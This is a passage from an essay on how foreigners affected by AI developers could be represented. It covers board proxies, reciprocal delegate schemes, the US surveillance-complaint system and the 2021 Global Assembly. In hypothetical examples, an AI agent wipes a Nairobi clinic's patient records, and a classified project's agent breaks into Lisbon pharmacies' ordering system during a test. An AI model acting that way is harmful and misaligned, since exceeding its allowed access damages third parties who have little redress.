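Secrecy is probably the best reason for a proxy. A developer won't show the results of its tests on an unreleased model to thousands of Kenyans, and some results could help criminals. It might show them to one trusted person, much as some courts let security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, see evidence withheld from the person they act for. Expertise is another reason. *Shifting Borders, Shifting Political Representation* points out that even citizens struggle to influence informal border policy, because following it takes time and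 often legal knowledge. The same is true of rules that companies and officials work out in private meetings. A proxy can also speak for people whose governments would punish them for speaking, and for people who don't yet know that a decision will affect them.

None of this justifies using a proxy for every decision. Deciding how a chatbot should discuss religion requires no secret information, and ordinary believers know more about the subject than a proxy in San Francisco does. Using a proxy for that kind of decision may make things worse, because the developer can say that foreigners already have a representative and stop asking them.

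Choosing a few foreigners to speak for the rest also creates problems. *The voice of youth?* examined youth representation in global health governance through policy documents and interviews with young participants at three major events. Barriers and inequalities limited what the participants could do at those events. The study also raises the concern that presenting "youth" as a constituency can lend legitimacy to the institutions involved. A developer that gave one seat to "the Global South" would raise the same concern, since a banker in Lagos and a herder in Mongolia have little in common beyond living outside the West.

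### Delegates from abroad

If another country chooses the delegate, its people have someone at home to blame. Jeremy Bentham suggested something like this in 1789, when he proposed that the French and English legislatures exchange a few members. As Niesen recounts, Bentham hoped the exchange would wear away the two nations' "antipathies and jealousies". He didn't settle whether the visiting members would vote or who would select them.

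By 1822 Bentham had dropped the exchange and advised parliaments to admit a few foreigners whether or not the other country did the same. He denied them a vote because he wanted them for their information, as one might want a witness or an advocate, and thought that giving them a judge's power would only spoil that information. Their right to propose motions is still valuable because it lets a foreign member force parliament to discuss a subject it would rather avoid, even though she can't vote on it.

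The host parliament would pick these members from countries with similar constitutions. They would be proxies more than delegates, since people in their home countries would neither choose nor remove them. A developer could easily copy this version by inviting foreigners it already likes.

The political scientist Philippe Schmitter revived the exchange in 1997 in a modest form. Neighbouring states would give each other two or three seats in parliament, with the right to speak and see documents but not to vote. Schmitter thought these delegates could give early warning by drawing public attention to laws that might hurt people in their home countries. The right to see documents matters as much as the right to speak, because a delegate who learns of an AI release from the newspapers can't warn anyone in time.

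Joachim Blatter's proposal goes furthest. He would let citizens of one country vote in another's parliamentary elections if the other country's citizens could do the same in theirs. The representatives they elected would have full votes in parliament. Unlike Bentham's members, they would answer to foreign voters, who could replace them.

Blatter meant this for the European Union, and most of the criticism concerns its use there. Sofia Näsström considers it "too little too late", according to Niesen, who agrees because EU citizens already elect a common parliament, so swapping votes between national ones would be a step backwards. Ludvig Beckman objects that the scheme seems to need countries with similar institutions. Anna Meine and Rainer Bauböck find it unclear which people would have authority over the new representatives. Bauböck also judges the plan by the all-affected and all-subjected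 principles, a test Niesen thinks is too narrow. Michael Frazer sees more value in it because foreigners can tell members of parliament things they don't know.

Niesen's own answer is to follow Bentham and give foreigners no vote. People who fear that the scheme includes too many outsiders would then have less to object to, but he admits that foreigners would also have less effect on decisions.

None of these writers had AI developers in mind, and reciprocity works poorly in the American case. Kenya could offer the United States two seats in its parliament, but the United States has little reason to want them. A seat in the Dutch parliament might be worth more, because a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Reciprocal schemes therefore favour countries that already have something to bargain with. Beckman's objection also applies here. An exchange limited to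 similar democracies would leave out China, which has more than a sixth of the world's population.

### Non-voting members of the US Congress

The United States has long had members of Congress who can speak in debates but can't vote when the House passes a law. Six sit in the House of Representatives today, for the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, Guam, American Samoa, the US Virgin Islands and the Northern Mariana Islands. They can also introduce bills and vote in committees, which is more than Bentham proposed for foreigners.

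At times the House has also let delegates vote on amendments in the Committee of the Whole, a procedure for debating bills. When it introduced this rule in 1993, it required a second vote without the delegates if their votes had decided the result. By the counterfactual test, their votes could almost never matter, because they would stand only when the outcome would have been the same without them.

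Delegates have won concessions from Congress by persistence. In 2016, after decades of pressure from Guam's delegates, Congress approved payments to islanders who had suffered under Japanese occupation in the Second World War. Many of the victims had died by then, and the money came out of federal tax revenue that would otherwise have gone to Guam's government.

All six speak for people who live on US soil, most of whom are US citizens and could vote for Congress if they moved to a state. The Philippine resident commissioners are a closer precedent for representing outsiders. The United States took the Philippines from Spain in 1898. From 1907 until independence in 1946, the islands sent commissioners to the House, two at a time until 1935 and one after that. Filipinos owed allegiance to the United States but were not US citizens. Their legislature chose the first commissioners, although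 the US president appointed its upper house until 1916.

Manuel Quezon, commissioner from 1909 to 1916, lobbied hard for the Jones Act of 1916, which gave Filipinos an elected senate and promised independence once they had a stable government. He deserves some of the credit, since he worked closely with the bill's sponsor and explained Filipino demands to members of Congress who knew little about the islands. But the Democrats had favoured independence since 1900, and by 1916 they held the White House and both chambers. Quezon probably affected the timing and wording of the promise more than whether Congress made one.

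The commissioners had asked for independence for a generation, but Congress didn't set a timetable that took effect until 1934. By then enough US voters wanted it too, because farmers sought protection from Philippine sugar and coconut oil and unions wanted to keep Filipino workers out. The act met those voters' terms, cutting Filipino immigration to 50 people a year. In 1946, with a commissioner still sitting in the House, Congress denied most veterans' benefits to Filipinos who had fought under US command.

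So the commissioners were most useful when a powerful group of Americans already wanted something similar, and they could do little when Americans stood to save money at Filipinos' expense, which is consistent with Dulany's argument.

### One seat on the board

Suppose a US developer's nine directors must decide by majority vote on a three-month delay to the agent that threatens the woman's job in Nairobi. If each director independently has a 30 per cent chance of favouring the delay, the chance that it passes is about 10 per cent.

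If an outsider who is certain to vote for a delay replaces one of the nine directors, the chance of a delay rises from 10 to about 19 per cent. If she instead joins as a tenth member without a vote, the chance depends on how persuasive she is. It stays at 10 per cent if she persuades nobody. It rises to about 17 per cent if she raises each director's chance of favouring a delay from 30 to 35 per cent, and to about 27 per cent if she raises it to 40 per cent.

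A good speaker without a vote can therefore do more than a silent voter, though a voting director can also speak. Real directors are not independent, because they talk to each other and often follow the chief executive. One persuasive outsider could therefore be more effective than these figures indicate if she wins over the right person, and useless otherwise.

Who fills the seat makes a large difference. A virtual representative is one of the existing American directors. She may well delay an agent that leaks customers' bank details, because American customers would suffer too. She has much less reason to delay one that mainly harms workers who answer emails in Kenya, particularly if the company's shareholders gain from it.

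A surrogate might be a director who grew up in Nairobi and takes an interest in African workers. He knows more about them and will probably raise their problems without prompting. But shareholders elected him and can replace him, and under ordinary US company law directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Some developers are public benefit corporations, whose directors must also weigh other people's interests. That gives him a legal basis to argue for a delay, but the woman has no right to sue if he stays quiet.

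The company could invite a self-appointed representative, such as the head of an international workers' charity. Her strongest form of protest would be to resign, since newspapers would report it and the company would lose some of the legitimacy it gained by inviting her, but she can do this only once. The company will also have chosen her over other charity heads, perhaps because she seemed unlikely to resign.

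An official proxy would hold her seat under a law or the company's charter, ideally for one long term, with access to test results and a right to a written answer. This looks like the most useful kind of proxy for decisions the company has to make in secret, though confidentiality would still limit what she could ask the people she represents. If she learned in March that the agent would be released in June, she couldn't ask workers in Nairobi what they thought of it without revealing the company's plans. But she could interview them every year about agents in general and bring their answers to the March meeting.

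A non-voting delegate from the Kenyan government might bring some diplomatic weight, and Kenyans' own leaders could recall the delegate. But the delegate would serve those leaders, who may want a data centre more than they want to protect customer-service jobs. The board would have to decide which of nearly 200 governments got a seat, and US officials would object to letting any of them see what an unreleased model can do to computer networks. If the US government ran the project itself, it would probably exclude all but a few close allies for that reason.

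A voting delegate on Blatter's model would have the most formal power, and Kenyans could choose her directly. In exchange, Americans would get a vote on a Kenyan board or public body whose decisions affect them, but it is hard to think of a Kenyan body that a US developer would accept as a fair trade.

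## Ombudspersons and cleared advocates: what the United States has already offered foreigners

An ombudsperson is an official who investigates complaints about an institution and reports on them or orders a remedy. She usually gets involved after a decision has been made, whereas a proxy on a board tries to change the decision before the company makes it. Sweden wrote the office of ombudsperson into its constitution in 1809, and many countries have since copied it.

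Ombudspersons can have up to four powers: to receive complaints, investigate them, recommend remedies, and order remedies. Suppose an American AI agent wipes the patient records of a clinic in Nairobi. An ombudsperson who can only receive complaints can record the clinic's complaint but can't act on it. If she can investigate, she can read the agent's logs and question the engineers. If she can recommend remedies, she can advise the developer to pay for the damage, and perhaps embarrass it by publishing her advice. If she can order remedies, she can make the developer pay. The power to order is of little use without the power to investigate, because she wouldn't know what to order.

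An ombudsperson compares what the developer did with rules that somebody else wrote, so the clinic will lose if those rules allowed the agent to do what it did. When setting policy, a delegate could argue for a better rule, whereas an ombudsperson who receives 50 similar complaints may point out that the rule is bad but usually can't change it. She also can't stop a training run just because foreigners think it too dangerous.

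The United States has already given some foreigners a form of proxy representation for complaints about surveillance by its intelligence agencies. This is the closest precedent for complaints about a secret AI project, because the agencies won't tell people abroad whether or how they are being watched.

### The Privacy Shield Ombudsperson

European Union law limits when companies can send personal data to countries that don't protect it adequately. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can declare a country's protection adequate, and companies can then send data there freely. In 2000 it approved an arrangement with the United States called Safe Harbor. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents that showed the scale of US surveillance. An Austrian law student, Max Schrems, then complained that Facebook was sending his data to the United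 States, where the agency could access it. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, struck down Safe Harbor in 2015.

Its replacement, Privacy Shield, began in 2016 and included an Ombudsperson to handle complaints about surveillance. The secretary of state gave the job to an under secretary who already had many other duties. Acting officials did the job for more than two years, until the Senate confirmed Keith Krach, whose main title was Under Secretary of State for Economic Growth, Energy and the Environment, in June 2019.

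Someone in Croatia who thought US intelligence had read her email could start by complaining to the country's data protection authority, without having to prove that anyone had spied on her. The authority would check that the complaint was complete and send it to a group of five national authorities, which would check it again and forward it to the State Department through an online platform. The Ombudsperson would then work with the officials who oversee the intelligence agencies, and the agencies' inspector general would make his own assessment.

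The reply to the teacher would have come back along the same route. It would have assured her that someone had investigated properly and that the agencies had either obeyed US law or corrected any breach. It would not have told her which, whether anyone had spied on her, or what any remedy was.

The promised remedies were substantial. According to the European Commission's *third annual review of the functioning of the EU-U.S. Privacy Shield* (2019), US officials confirmed that agencies would delete unlawfully collected data from every government database and remove references to it from intelligence reports. If an agency had broken the rules on whom it may target, the case would also go to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and could order wider changes.

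The Commission reported on just one complaint, which came through Croatia. It concerned an email account that had ceased to exist in 2012, four years before Privacy Shield began, and both sides agreed that the Ombudsperson couldn't consider it. The Commission nevertheless welcomed its "successful processing" as a sign that the mechanism could do its job. The complaint had been routed correctly, but it didn't test whether the Ombudsperson could make an intelligence agency delete anything.

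By then more than 5,000 companies had joined Privacy Shield, and the Commission's approval of it rested partly on the Ombudsperson. The office therefore provided considerable consultative cover, because it helped keep the data flowing without, as far as anyone outside could tell, changing anything the agencies did.

### Schrems II

Schrems had kept up his complaint against Facebook. On July 16, 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down Privacy Shield as well, in *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd, Maximillian Schrems*, known as Schrems II. The judges found that US law set no clear limits on the surveillance of foreigners and that the Ombudsperson did not make up for this.

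The judges started from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which entitles people to take a violation of their rights to an independent and impartial tribunal. The Ombudsperson was not independent because he belonged to the State Department, reported to the secretary of state who had appointed him, and had no particular protection against dismissal. If he found that an agency had broken the law, he would have to report it to the secretary, who might not welcome the finding.

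The judges also saw nothing to show that the ombudsperson could bind the agencies. The US government had promised that the agencies would correct any violation he found, but the judges saw no legal safeguard that a complainant could rely on if the agencies did not.

Many Americans thought this unfair. EU law mostly leaves national security to the member states, so the court was demanding a kind of protection from the United States that it couldn't always demand from EU governments. The charge of hypocrisy may be fair, but it doesn't make the Ombudsperson any stronger. A French citizen can also vote against her own government if its intelligence service mistreats her, but she has no vote in the United States.

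### The replacement: Executive Order 14086

In October 2022 President Biden signed Executive Order 14086, which set up a two-stage review of complaints. A civil liberties protection officer in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence investigates first. The complainant can then appeal to a new Data Protection Review Court. The European Commission accepted this process in July 2023 as part of a third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework.

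Complaints can come only from places that the US attorney general has designated. To designate a country, the attorney general must find that its laws protect Americans' data from its own spies, that it lets personal data go to the United States for commercial purposes, and that the designation serves US national interests. In 2023 and 2024 the attorney general designated the EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Britain and Switzerland, but not Kenya. Eligibility depends on where the data came from, so a Kenyan nurse living in Dublin can complain about her Irish email account, but her sister in Nairobi cannot complain about hers.

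The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, has published a *Template Complaint Form* (2024) for this purpose. It covers only signals intelligence, meaning the interception of communications, and only data that left the EU after July 10, 2023. The nurse would name the account she is worried about and show that it is hers. As under Privacy Shield, she would not need evidence that anyone had read her messages. The Irish authority would check her identity and send the complaint to the EDPB's secretariat, which would forward it to Washington in encrypted form.

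If the civil liberties officer finds a violation, he can order an agency to stop collecting the nurse's data, delete it or restrict who may see it. She has 60 days to appeal after the Irish authority tells her the outcome. If she appeals, three judges review her case, with help from a privacy office in the Justice Department.

The Review Court sits inside the Justice Department, so it is not a court in the ordinary American sense. The attorney general appoints its judges from outside the government for four-year terms. Even so, the new system fixes, at least on paper, the two faults the European judges found in the Ombudsperson.

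| | Privacy Shield Ombudsperson | Civil liberties officer | Data Protection Review Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belongs to | State Department | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Justice Department |
| Can bind the agencies | No | Yes, unless the Review Court disagrees | Yes |
| Protection from dismissal | None in particular | The director may not dismiss the officer over a review, except for causes such as misconduct | The attorney general may not dismiss a judge during a term, except for similar causes |
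| Advocate for the complainant's interests | No | No | Yes |
| Tells the complainant whether an agency broke the law | No | No | No |

### What the special advocate can do

If the nurse appeals, she will never see the agency's file or attend a hearing. The judges would then have only her complaint to weigh against the US intelligence community's case, so they choose a security-cleared special advocate to read the file and argue for her interests.

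Britain has used special advocates since the late 1990s, at first in deportation cases that involved secret evidence. The British advocate can talk freely with the person she acts for until she reads the secret file. After that she needs permission. If a secret report places him in Damascus on a certain night, she can challenge the report, but she can't ask him where he was. In a 2009 case about terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without trial, the European Court of Human Rights held that an advocate could do little for a suspect who knew too little about the allegations to give her useful instructions.

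The American advocate is even more distant from the nurse, because she is not the nurse's lawyer. She may send the nurse written questions, but only after officials have checked that the questions reveal nothing secret. She may not describe what is in the file or confirm that the agencies have one.

This probably does less damage than it would in a deportation case, where a man accused of visiting Damascus may have an alibi that only he knows. The nurse has nothing similar to offer, since the important facts, such as who read her email and on what authority, are all in the agency's records. A good advocate can find a breach there without the nurse's help. But the advocate cannot tell the judges how the breach affected the nurse unless the nurse mentioned it in her complaint.

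### The same answer either way

At the end of each stage, the nurse gets a standard answer stating that the review either found no violation or led to a decision that requires a remedy. She would get the same answer whether or not an agency had broken the law, so she learns only that a review took place. If she thought beforehand that there was a 20 per cent chance of a violation, she should still think so afterwards.

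There is a decent reason for not giving complainants a clear answer. If innocent people got one, a foreign spy could file a complaint to find out whether the Americans were watching him. The agencies can still delete a complainant's data, so she may have influenced what they did without ever finding out. The order requires the Commerce Department to check at least every five years whether the agencies have declassified anything about her complaint. If they have, she may be able to ask for it under freedom of information law.

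The officer could publish totals while keeping each person's result secret. If he announced that he had reviewed 400 complaints and ordered remedies in seven, spies would learn little, and Europeans could judge whether he ever finds anything wrong. A total for a single complaint would reveal that person's result, so he might have to wait until he had dozens.

The Commission's 2019 review reported that the Ombudsperson had a small caseload. Comparable figures for the civil liberties officer and the Review Court are harder to find, and the answers sent to complainants could not provide them. For now, outsiders have to judge the newer system mostly by its rules.

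### Latombe's challenge

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, to annul the Commission's approval of the new framework. The court ruled against him on September 3, 2025. According to *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* (Nash, 2025), he had called the Review Court a "para-judicial body under the executive power". He pointed out that the attorney general can appoint the Review Court's judges only after consulting the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member US watchdog that is itself part of the executive.

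The General Court replied that the board must be bipartisan and that its members can't hold other government posts. It looked at the rules on who can become a judge of the Review Court, how the executive oversees the judges and what effect their decisions have, and concluded that the Review Court was independent and impartial. It also held that the Review Court could provide enough supervision by reviewing surveillance afterwards, even though no judge had to approve bulk collection in advance. (Bulk collection means gathering large amounts of data without picking out particular targets.)

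President Trump fired the board's three Democratic members early in his second term, and Nash reported in November 2025 that it lacked a quorum and probably couldn't open new investigations. Biden's order encourages the board to check every year whether the officer and the Review Court are handling complaints promptly and getting the information they need. Without a working board, there may be no independent review of the files, which complainants can't read themselves.

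None of this could help Latombe, because judges in a case like his consider only whether the Commission acted lawfully when it gave its approval in July 2023. Written promises of independence look much the same even after a president starts firing people. A later case arising from an individual complaint could examine how the system has worked since July 2023.

Latombe appealed on October 31, 2025. The notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025), lists four grounds:

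1. The rules for appointing and dismissing the Review Court's judges don't make it independent.
2. It is not a tribunal "established by law", because it rests on an executive order and a regulation.
3. Bulk collection should need approval in advance.
4. The president can secretly change the list of purposes for which agencies may collect data in bulk.

The last point matters most to anyone who wants to copy the model. The Review Court decides whether an agency broke US rules, so a president who dislikes its decisions can change the rules instead of defying it. In some cases he can do so without telling anyone, and the next complaint about the same practice will fail.

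The Court of Justice may never reach these questions. EU Law Analysis (2025) explained that someone who asks for annulment must show both that the decision is wrong and that it directly affects him. The General Court skipped the question of direct effect, and Nash thought the Court of Justice might dismiss an appeal on that ground. Duball (2026) reported in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that Latombe was still waiting for a judgment in November 2026.

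### Trump v. Slaughter

The US Supreme Court has since made it harder to protect any American official from dismissal, in a case named after Rebecca Slaughter. She was one of the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) whom Trump fired in March 2025. The FTC enforces the privacy promises that US companies make under the framework. A 1914 law allowed Trump to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he claimed none of these.

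On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) explains that the majority read the Constitution to let the president remove his subordinates at will. Only an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power" may be exempt. The decision leaves little of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had let Congress create agencies whose members the president couldn't remove at will.

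Max Schrems's campaign group, noyb, responded the same day with *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*. In it, Schrems called on the European Commission to withdraw its approval in an orderly way, since EU law requires independent oversight of data protection. The Commission had relied on the FTC's independence. Its 2023 decision cited the limits on dismissal that the Supreme Court has now struck down, as Mondaq's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions For EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) notes. In July the EDPB asked for a review, and in August Schrems told journalists that his lawyers were drafting a new case.

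Officials on both sides are calmer. According to Duball, Louisa Klingvall of the Commission told a conference in November 2026 that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework and has less to do with government access to data. She is right that the FTC has no part in complaints about spying. The Review Court's judges also lost no protection directly, because Congress had never given them any. Their protection comes from Biden's order and a Justice Department regulation, and it restrains the attorney general. noyb argues that it doesn't bind the president, who could change the order at any time.

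The ruling does more damage to hopes of improving the system. Before it, the obvious next step was for Congress to write the Review Court into a statute and protect its judges from removal for a fixed term. To defend such a statute now, its supporters would probably have to show that a body that orders intelligence agencies to delete data exercises no executive power, which sounds difficult.

Congress could give the job to ordinary federal judges instead, since a president can't fire them. But federal courts hear only people who can show a concrete injury. In 2013 the Supreme Court turned away a group of lawyers, journalists and campaigners because they couldn't prove that the government's secret surveillance had intercepted their messages. The Review Court doesn't require that proof. A foreigner may therefore have to choose between a tribunal that will hear her but depends on the president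 and an independent court that probably won't hear her.

### Did the threat to data transfers improve the design?

The United States may have offered foreigners better redress each time because Europe could cut off the data. The order of events fits this explanation. Safe Harbor had no way to complain about surveillance, the Court of Justice struck it down, and the Ombudsperson followed. The court then struck down Privacy Shield too, and its replacement had the two features the judges had found missing. US companies also had a great deal to lose. In early 2022 Meta told investors that it would probably have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe if it could no longer send data to the United States.

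The counterfactual test, though, depends on how likely the Review Court would have been without the threat. By 2022 Joe Biden had replaced Donald Trump and wanted to repair relations with allies, so his administration might have strengthened the Ombudsperson without any pressure from judges.

Two provisions of Biden's order make general goodwill a less likely explanation. The order requires agencies to limit surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate, and this applies to foreigners everywhere, including Kenyans. But only people whose data comes from designated places have the right to complain, and a place can't qualify unless it lets data flow to the United States. If goodwill had been the cause, it is hard to see why the right would be limited to those places. Britain and Switzerland, which soon joined the EU on the list, have data laws much like the EU's and could also have restricted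 transfers.

Events before the first court ruling support the same reading. In January 2014, a few months after Snowden's leaks, President Obama issued a directive, PPD-28, that gave foreigners some of the privacy protections Americans had. No European court had yet intervened, so embarrassment and diplomacy were probably enough to get new rules, though not a remedy. The US government later told the Court of Justice that the directive gave people no rights they could enforce against the government in court.

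The threat to data transfers probably did produce the better design, although many companies kept sending data after Schrems II under standard contracts that European law also allows. These companies were paying lawyers to manage a risk that might become much more expensive, and their complaints carried more weight in Washington than those of an individual European.

The pressure came from judges whom neither government could dismiss, and they acted because one private citizen was unusually stubborn. The European Commission, which also wanted the data to flow, had instead approved the Ombudsperson and defended it after its single failed complaint. Outsiders who rely on their own government to press their claims may find that it settles early.

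None of this shows that surveillance changed. Better reviewers improve the design of the system, and they may have led agencies to delete data they would otherwise have kept. But the secrecy that protects the agencies' methods also hides whether the leverage gained Europeans more than an improvement on paper.

### A complaint about a classified AI project

Suppose a newspaper reports in 2028 that the US government is training a powerful model on a classified network. Its training data includes emails that intelligence agencies intercepted in Europe. During a test, one of the project's agents also got into Lisbon pharmacies' ordering system and broke it for a week. A Portuguese pharmacist who lost 4,000 euros files a complaint asking the project to remove her emails and pay for her losses, and asking the government to stop the training run before something worse happens.

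Her emails are the only part that fits the existing system. Portugal is on the list, the emails were intercepted, and she can give the address of her account. Her complaint would go to the civil liberties officer, whose boss, the director of national intelligence, also runs the Super Intelligence Force as of late 2026. Biden's order forbids the director to interfere with the officer's review, but an officer thinking about his next job may still be influenced by the director's interest in the project's success.

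If he finds nothing wrong, she can appeal. A special advocate would then read the file and could ask, for example, whether a rule that lets analysts read intercepted emails also lets engineers train a model on them. The pharmacist might never have thought of that question, and the advocate can put it to judges who can act on the answer.

If the advocate wins, the violation may be hard to remedy. Deleting the emails from a database is easy, but it doesn't remove what the model has already learned from them. Doing that properly might mean retraining the model without them, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The reviewers can order measures that fully redress the violation of her rights. Nobody knows whether they would order retraining for one pharmacist, but they would probably settle for deletion and tighter access. She would get the standard answer and still not know the outcome.

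The system doesn't cover her 4,000 euros, because breaking into an ordering system doesn't count as misusing her intercepted data. US law also bars most lawsuits against the government over harm suffered abroad. Her demand to stop the training run is not really a complaint in this sense, since no rule forbids the run, and she needs a delegate or a vote to pursue it. The woman in Nairobi who lost her customer-service job would fail sooner, because Kenya isn't on the list and no agency misused her data.

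An AI ombudsperson could do better if the government widened its remit to cover damage by AI agents as well as the misuse of data, and let it pay compensation. It would need advocates who understand how models work. It would also need the power to suspend an activity while it investigates, because a remedy may do little good once a model has been released or a training run has finished. Officials would object that a hostile government could delay an American project by encouraging thousands of its citizens to complain. Having national authorities screen complaints first, as in Europe's system, could partly address this. But that works badly for a dissident who fears her own country's authority.

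A private developer would find some of this easier. The Slaughter ruling doesn't restrict companies, only Congress, so a developer could give its own ombudsperson a seven-year contract with a large payment if it dismissed her early. That would protect her more firmly than Congress can now protect most officials who might investigate the president's project. The company could also let her publish her findings, except for details that would help criminals. This would help the pharmacist only if the agent had belonged to a company that made the offer before the agent reached Lisbon.

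## Global mini-publics and the 2021 Global Assembly on climate

Organisers can also hear from outsiders directly, instead of relying on a proxy or waiting for complaints to an ombudsperson. Eight billion people can't hold a discussion together, so an organiser can choose a hundred of them by lot, teach them about a subject, let them debate it and ask for their recommendations. Political scientists call such a group a mini-public. A citizens' assembly is a mini-public with enough members and time to write policy proposals.

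Citizens' assemblies choose members by lot so that they roughly match the population's mix of ages, incomes and opinions. A fair draw should achieve this, and it can also reach people who would never volunteer for a consultation or stand for election. Members don't have to please a party, a donor or voters. But they also have no mandate, because the public never authorised them to act on its behalf and can't replace them if it dislikes what they say.

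The first citizens' assembly with members from around the world, the Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis, met online in late 2021. In the assembly's *People’s Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth*, the members wrote that a lottery had selected them "to represent the interests of the citizens". A lottery can support only the smaller claim that Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) made in their evaluation, *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, that each member represented only herself and the group as a whole approximated a sample of humanity.

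### What 100 people can resemble

The world had about 7.9 billion people in 2021, so each of 100 seats represented about 79 million. The United States, with a little over 4 per cent of the world's population, could expect about four seats, and most countries could expect less than one. If every seat is filled by drawing a person at random from the whole world, a country with a share p of the population has a (1 − p)^100 chance of getting no seat. For a country with 1 per cent of the population, that chance is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent.

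| Place | Share of humanity | Chance of no member in a simple draw | Members in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 18.2% | Practically zero | 18 |
| United States | 4.3% | 1% | 5 |
| Mexico | 1.6% | 20% | 0 |
| Germany | 1.05% | 35% | 1 |
| Kenya | 0.7% | 50% | 0 |
| Pacific islands | 0.15% | 86% | 0 |

The last column is based on the list of seats in Curato and colleagues. Kenya had none, so the woman in Nairobi could not have taken part. Japan, with about 125 million people, also had none. This was due to chance, not bias, but chance can exclude the people with the most at stake. Haiti, the Bahamas and the Pacific islands, all badly exposed to climate change, got no seat. Curato and colleagues suggest that future organisers might favour the places a decision affects most. Organisers would then have to say in advance which places those are, which is easier for rising seas than for a new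 AI system.

A sample of 100 also measures opinion imprecisely. If exactly half of humanity supports a proposal, between about 40 and 60 members would support it in 95 out of 100 simple random draws, because the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or about 10 percentage points. A vote of 56 to 44 is therefore weak evidence that most people in the world agree. An assembly of 400 would halve the margin, but its members would find it harder to talk to each other. World Wide Views, a consultation before the 2015 Paris climate summit, involved 10,000 people from 76 countries. They met for only one day and in separate national debates, as Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues note in *Analysing the Global Assembly’s influence* (2025).

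The margin applies to members' views when they arrive. After weeks of lessons and discussion, their votes are an estimate of what humanity would think if everyone had read the same booklet and attended the same sessions. Organisers could test how reliable that estimate is by running two assemblies at once and comparing the results, though this would double the cost.

### How the organisers found their members

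No government or UN body commissioned the Global Assembly. Its strategy was decided by the Central Circle, a group of ten people from its founding organisations. Six worked in Europe, three in Africa and one in Asia, and most had a background in citizen participation. Some already had relationships with the funders, whose money arrived later than the group expected. The group was determined to keep both governments and funders from influencing the process.

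In July 2021 a computer picked 100 points on a map of the world, which fell in 49 countries and territories. Populated areas were more likely to be picked, but each location had a cap so that the largest countries did not get too many seats. The organisers streamed the draw live and published the code.

A local organisation near each point, called a community host, then looked for candidates within 200 kilometres. The hosts found 675 people. A second draw selected one person from each point so that the group closely matched the world's population on gender, age, education and views about climate change. Half the members were women, 17 per cent were 60 or older, and about a third had left school before the age of 12 or never gone. When asked whether climate change was a global crisis, 32 per cent had said no, against a target of 33 per cent.

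The weak point was the hosts' search for candidates. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between a host and a member, so that hosts didn't sign up their friends. But the hosts were recruiting during the Covid-19 pandemic, and some worked in war zones or under authoritarian governments, where inviting strangers to an online political event can cause trouble. One host in a Latin American city said that recruiting people in the street might work in Europe but was too dangerous in that city. Some hosts turned to their own contacts instead, and several members told the evaluators that they knew their host from a language course or from working together. One of the founding partners argued against holding out for a perfect process.

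That is a fair defence of a first attempt, but the recruitment method still affects what the sample can show. A woman who knows the staff of a local charity may be better connected than her neighbour, and more sympathetic to the causes that charities support, even if both are 45 and left school at 14. Quotas can't correct for differences that nobody measured, so the real uncertainty about what humanity thinks is larger than 10 points by an unknown amount.

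### The question, the sessions and the declaration

The nine experts on the Knowledge and Wisdom Committee chose the assembly's question, which was how people could deal with climate change and the damage to nature fairly and effectively. According to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process*, they also developed the information booklet and chose the speakers for the weeks before the declaration. Assembly members could propose topics only for the sessions after the declaration.

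The assembly met for 68 hours over 11 weeks, from October 7 to December 18, 2021. Members did most of the work in groups of four to six, each with a facilitator and a notetaker, and all met together on Saturdays at noon, Greenwich time. Each member received 600 dollars, or about nine dollars an hour, not counting any time spent reading. This was a lot of money for a member who normally earned less than ten dollars a day, but a member in a conflict zone might have had to spend part of it on a safe place to attend from.

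English was the common language, and 64 per cent of the members needed an interpreter. Some interpreters were excellent, while others struggled with technical terms or reduced a long personal story to one sentence. A South Asian member who understood Hindi noticed that an interpreter was giving opinions the Hindi speaker hadn't expressed. English speakers seemed more confident and, according to several of the other members, dominated the conversation.

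Notetakers in 20 groups recorded what people said. Four editors and a coordinator merged similar comments into a draft of the members' declaration and recorded which comments had gone into each statement. The groups commented on the draft, the editors revised it, and the members voted on each statement. Each statement needed a simple majority, and all of them passed on the first vote.

A majority is easier to reach when the wording is broad. For instance, the members called for the world to treat ecocide, the severe destruction of nature, as a crime. Curato and colleagues observed that the groups justified this with principles few people would oppose, such as fairness, and didn't look closely at whether such a law would work.

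Members approved an interim draft of their declaration on October 30 and presented it on November 1 at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. They then watched the conference online, revised the text and approved the final version on December 18. The existence of two versions explains why Carnegie Endowment (2023) reports that members produced the declaration in December and presented it on November 1.

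Accounts of the assembly also differ on whether it had 100 members or 98. According to Global Assembly's *Facilitation Guide of the 2021 Core Assembly*, 100 people started, but one left after the opening session and another at the end of October. Losing only two was a considerable achievement, because some members found it hard to attend. One woman in South America travelled 12 kilometres by motorbike to the village where she met her host and interpreter, then back in time for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen.

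### What the evaluators found

Curato and colleagues observed sessions, analysed transcripts from a sample of the groups, surveyed the members six times and interviewed 63 people, 13 of them members. They chose members in difficult circumstances and interviewed them in their own languages to learn who had struggled and why. The evaluation is therefore better at finding problems than at showing how common they were.

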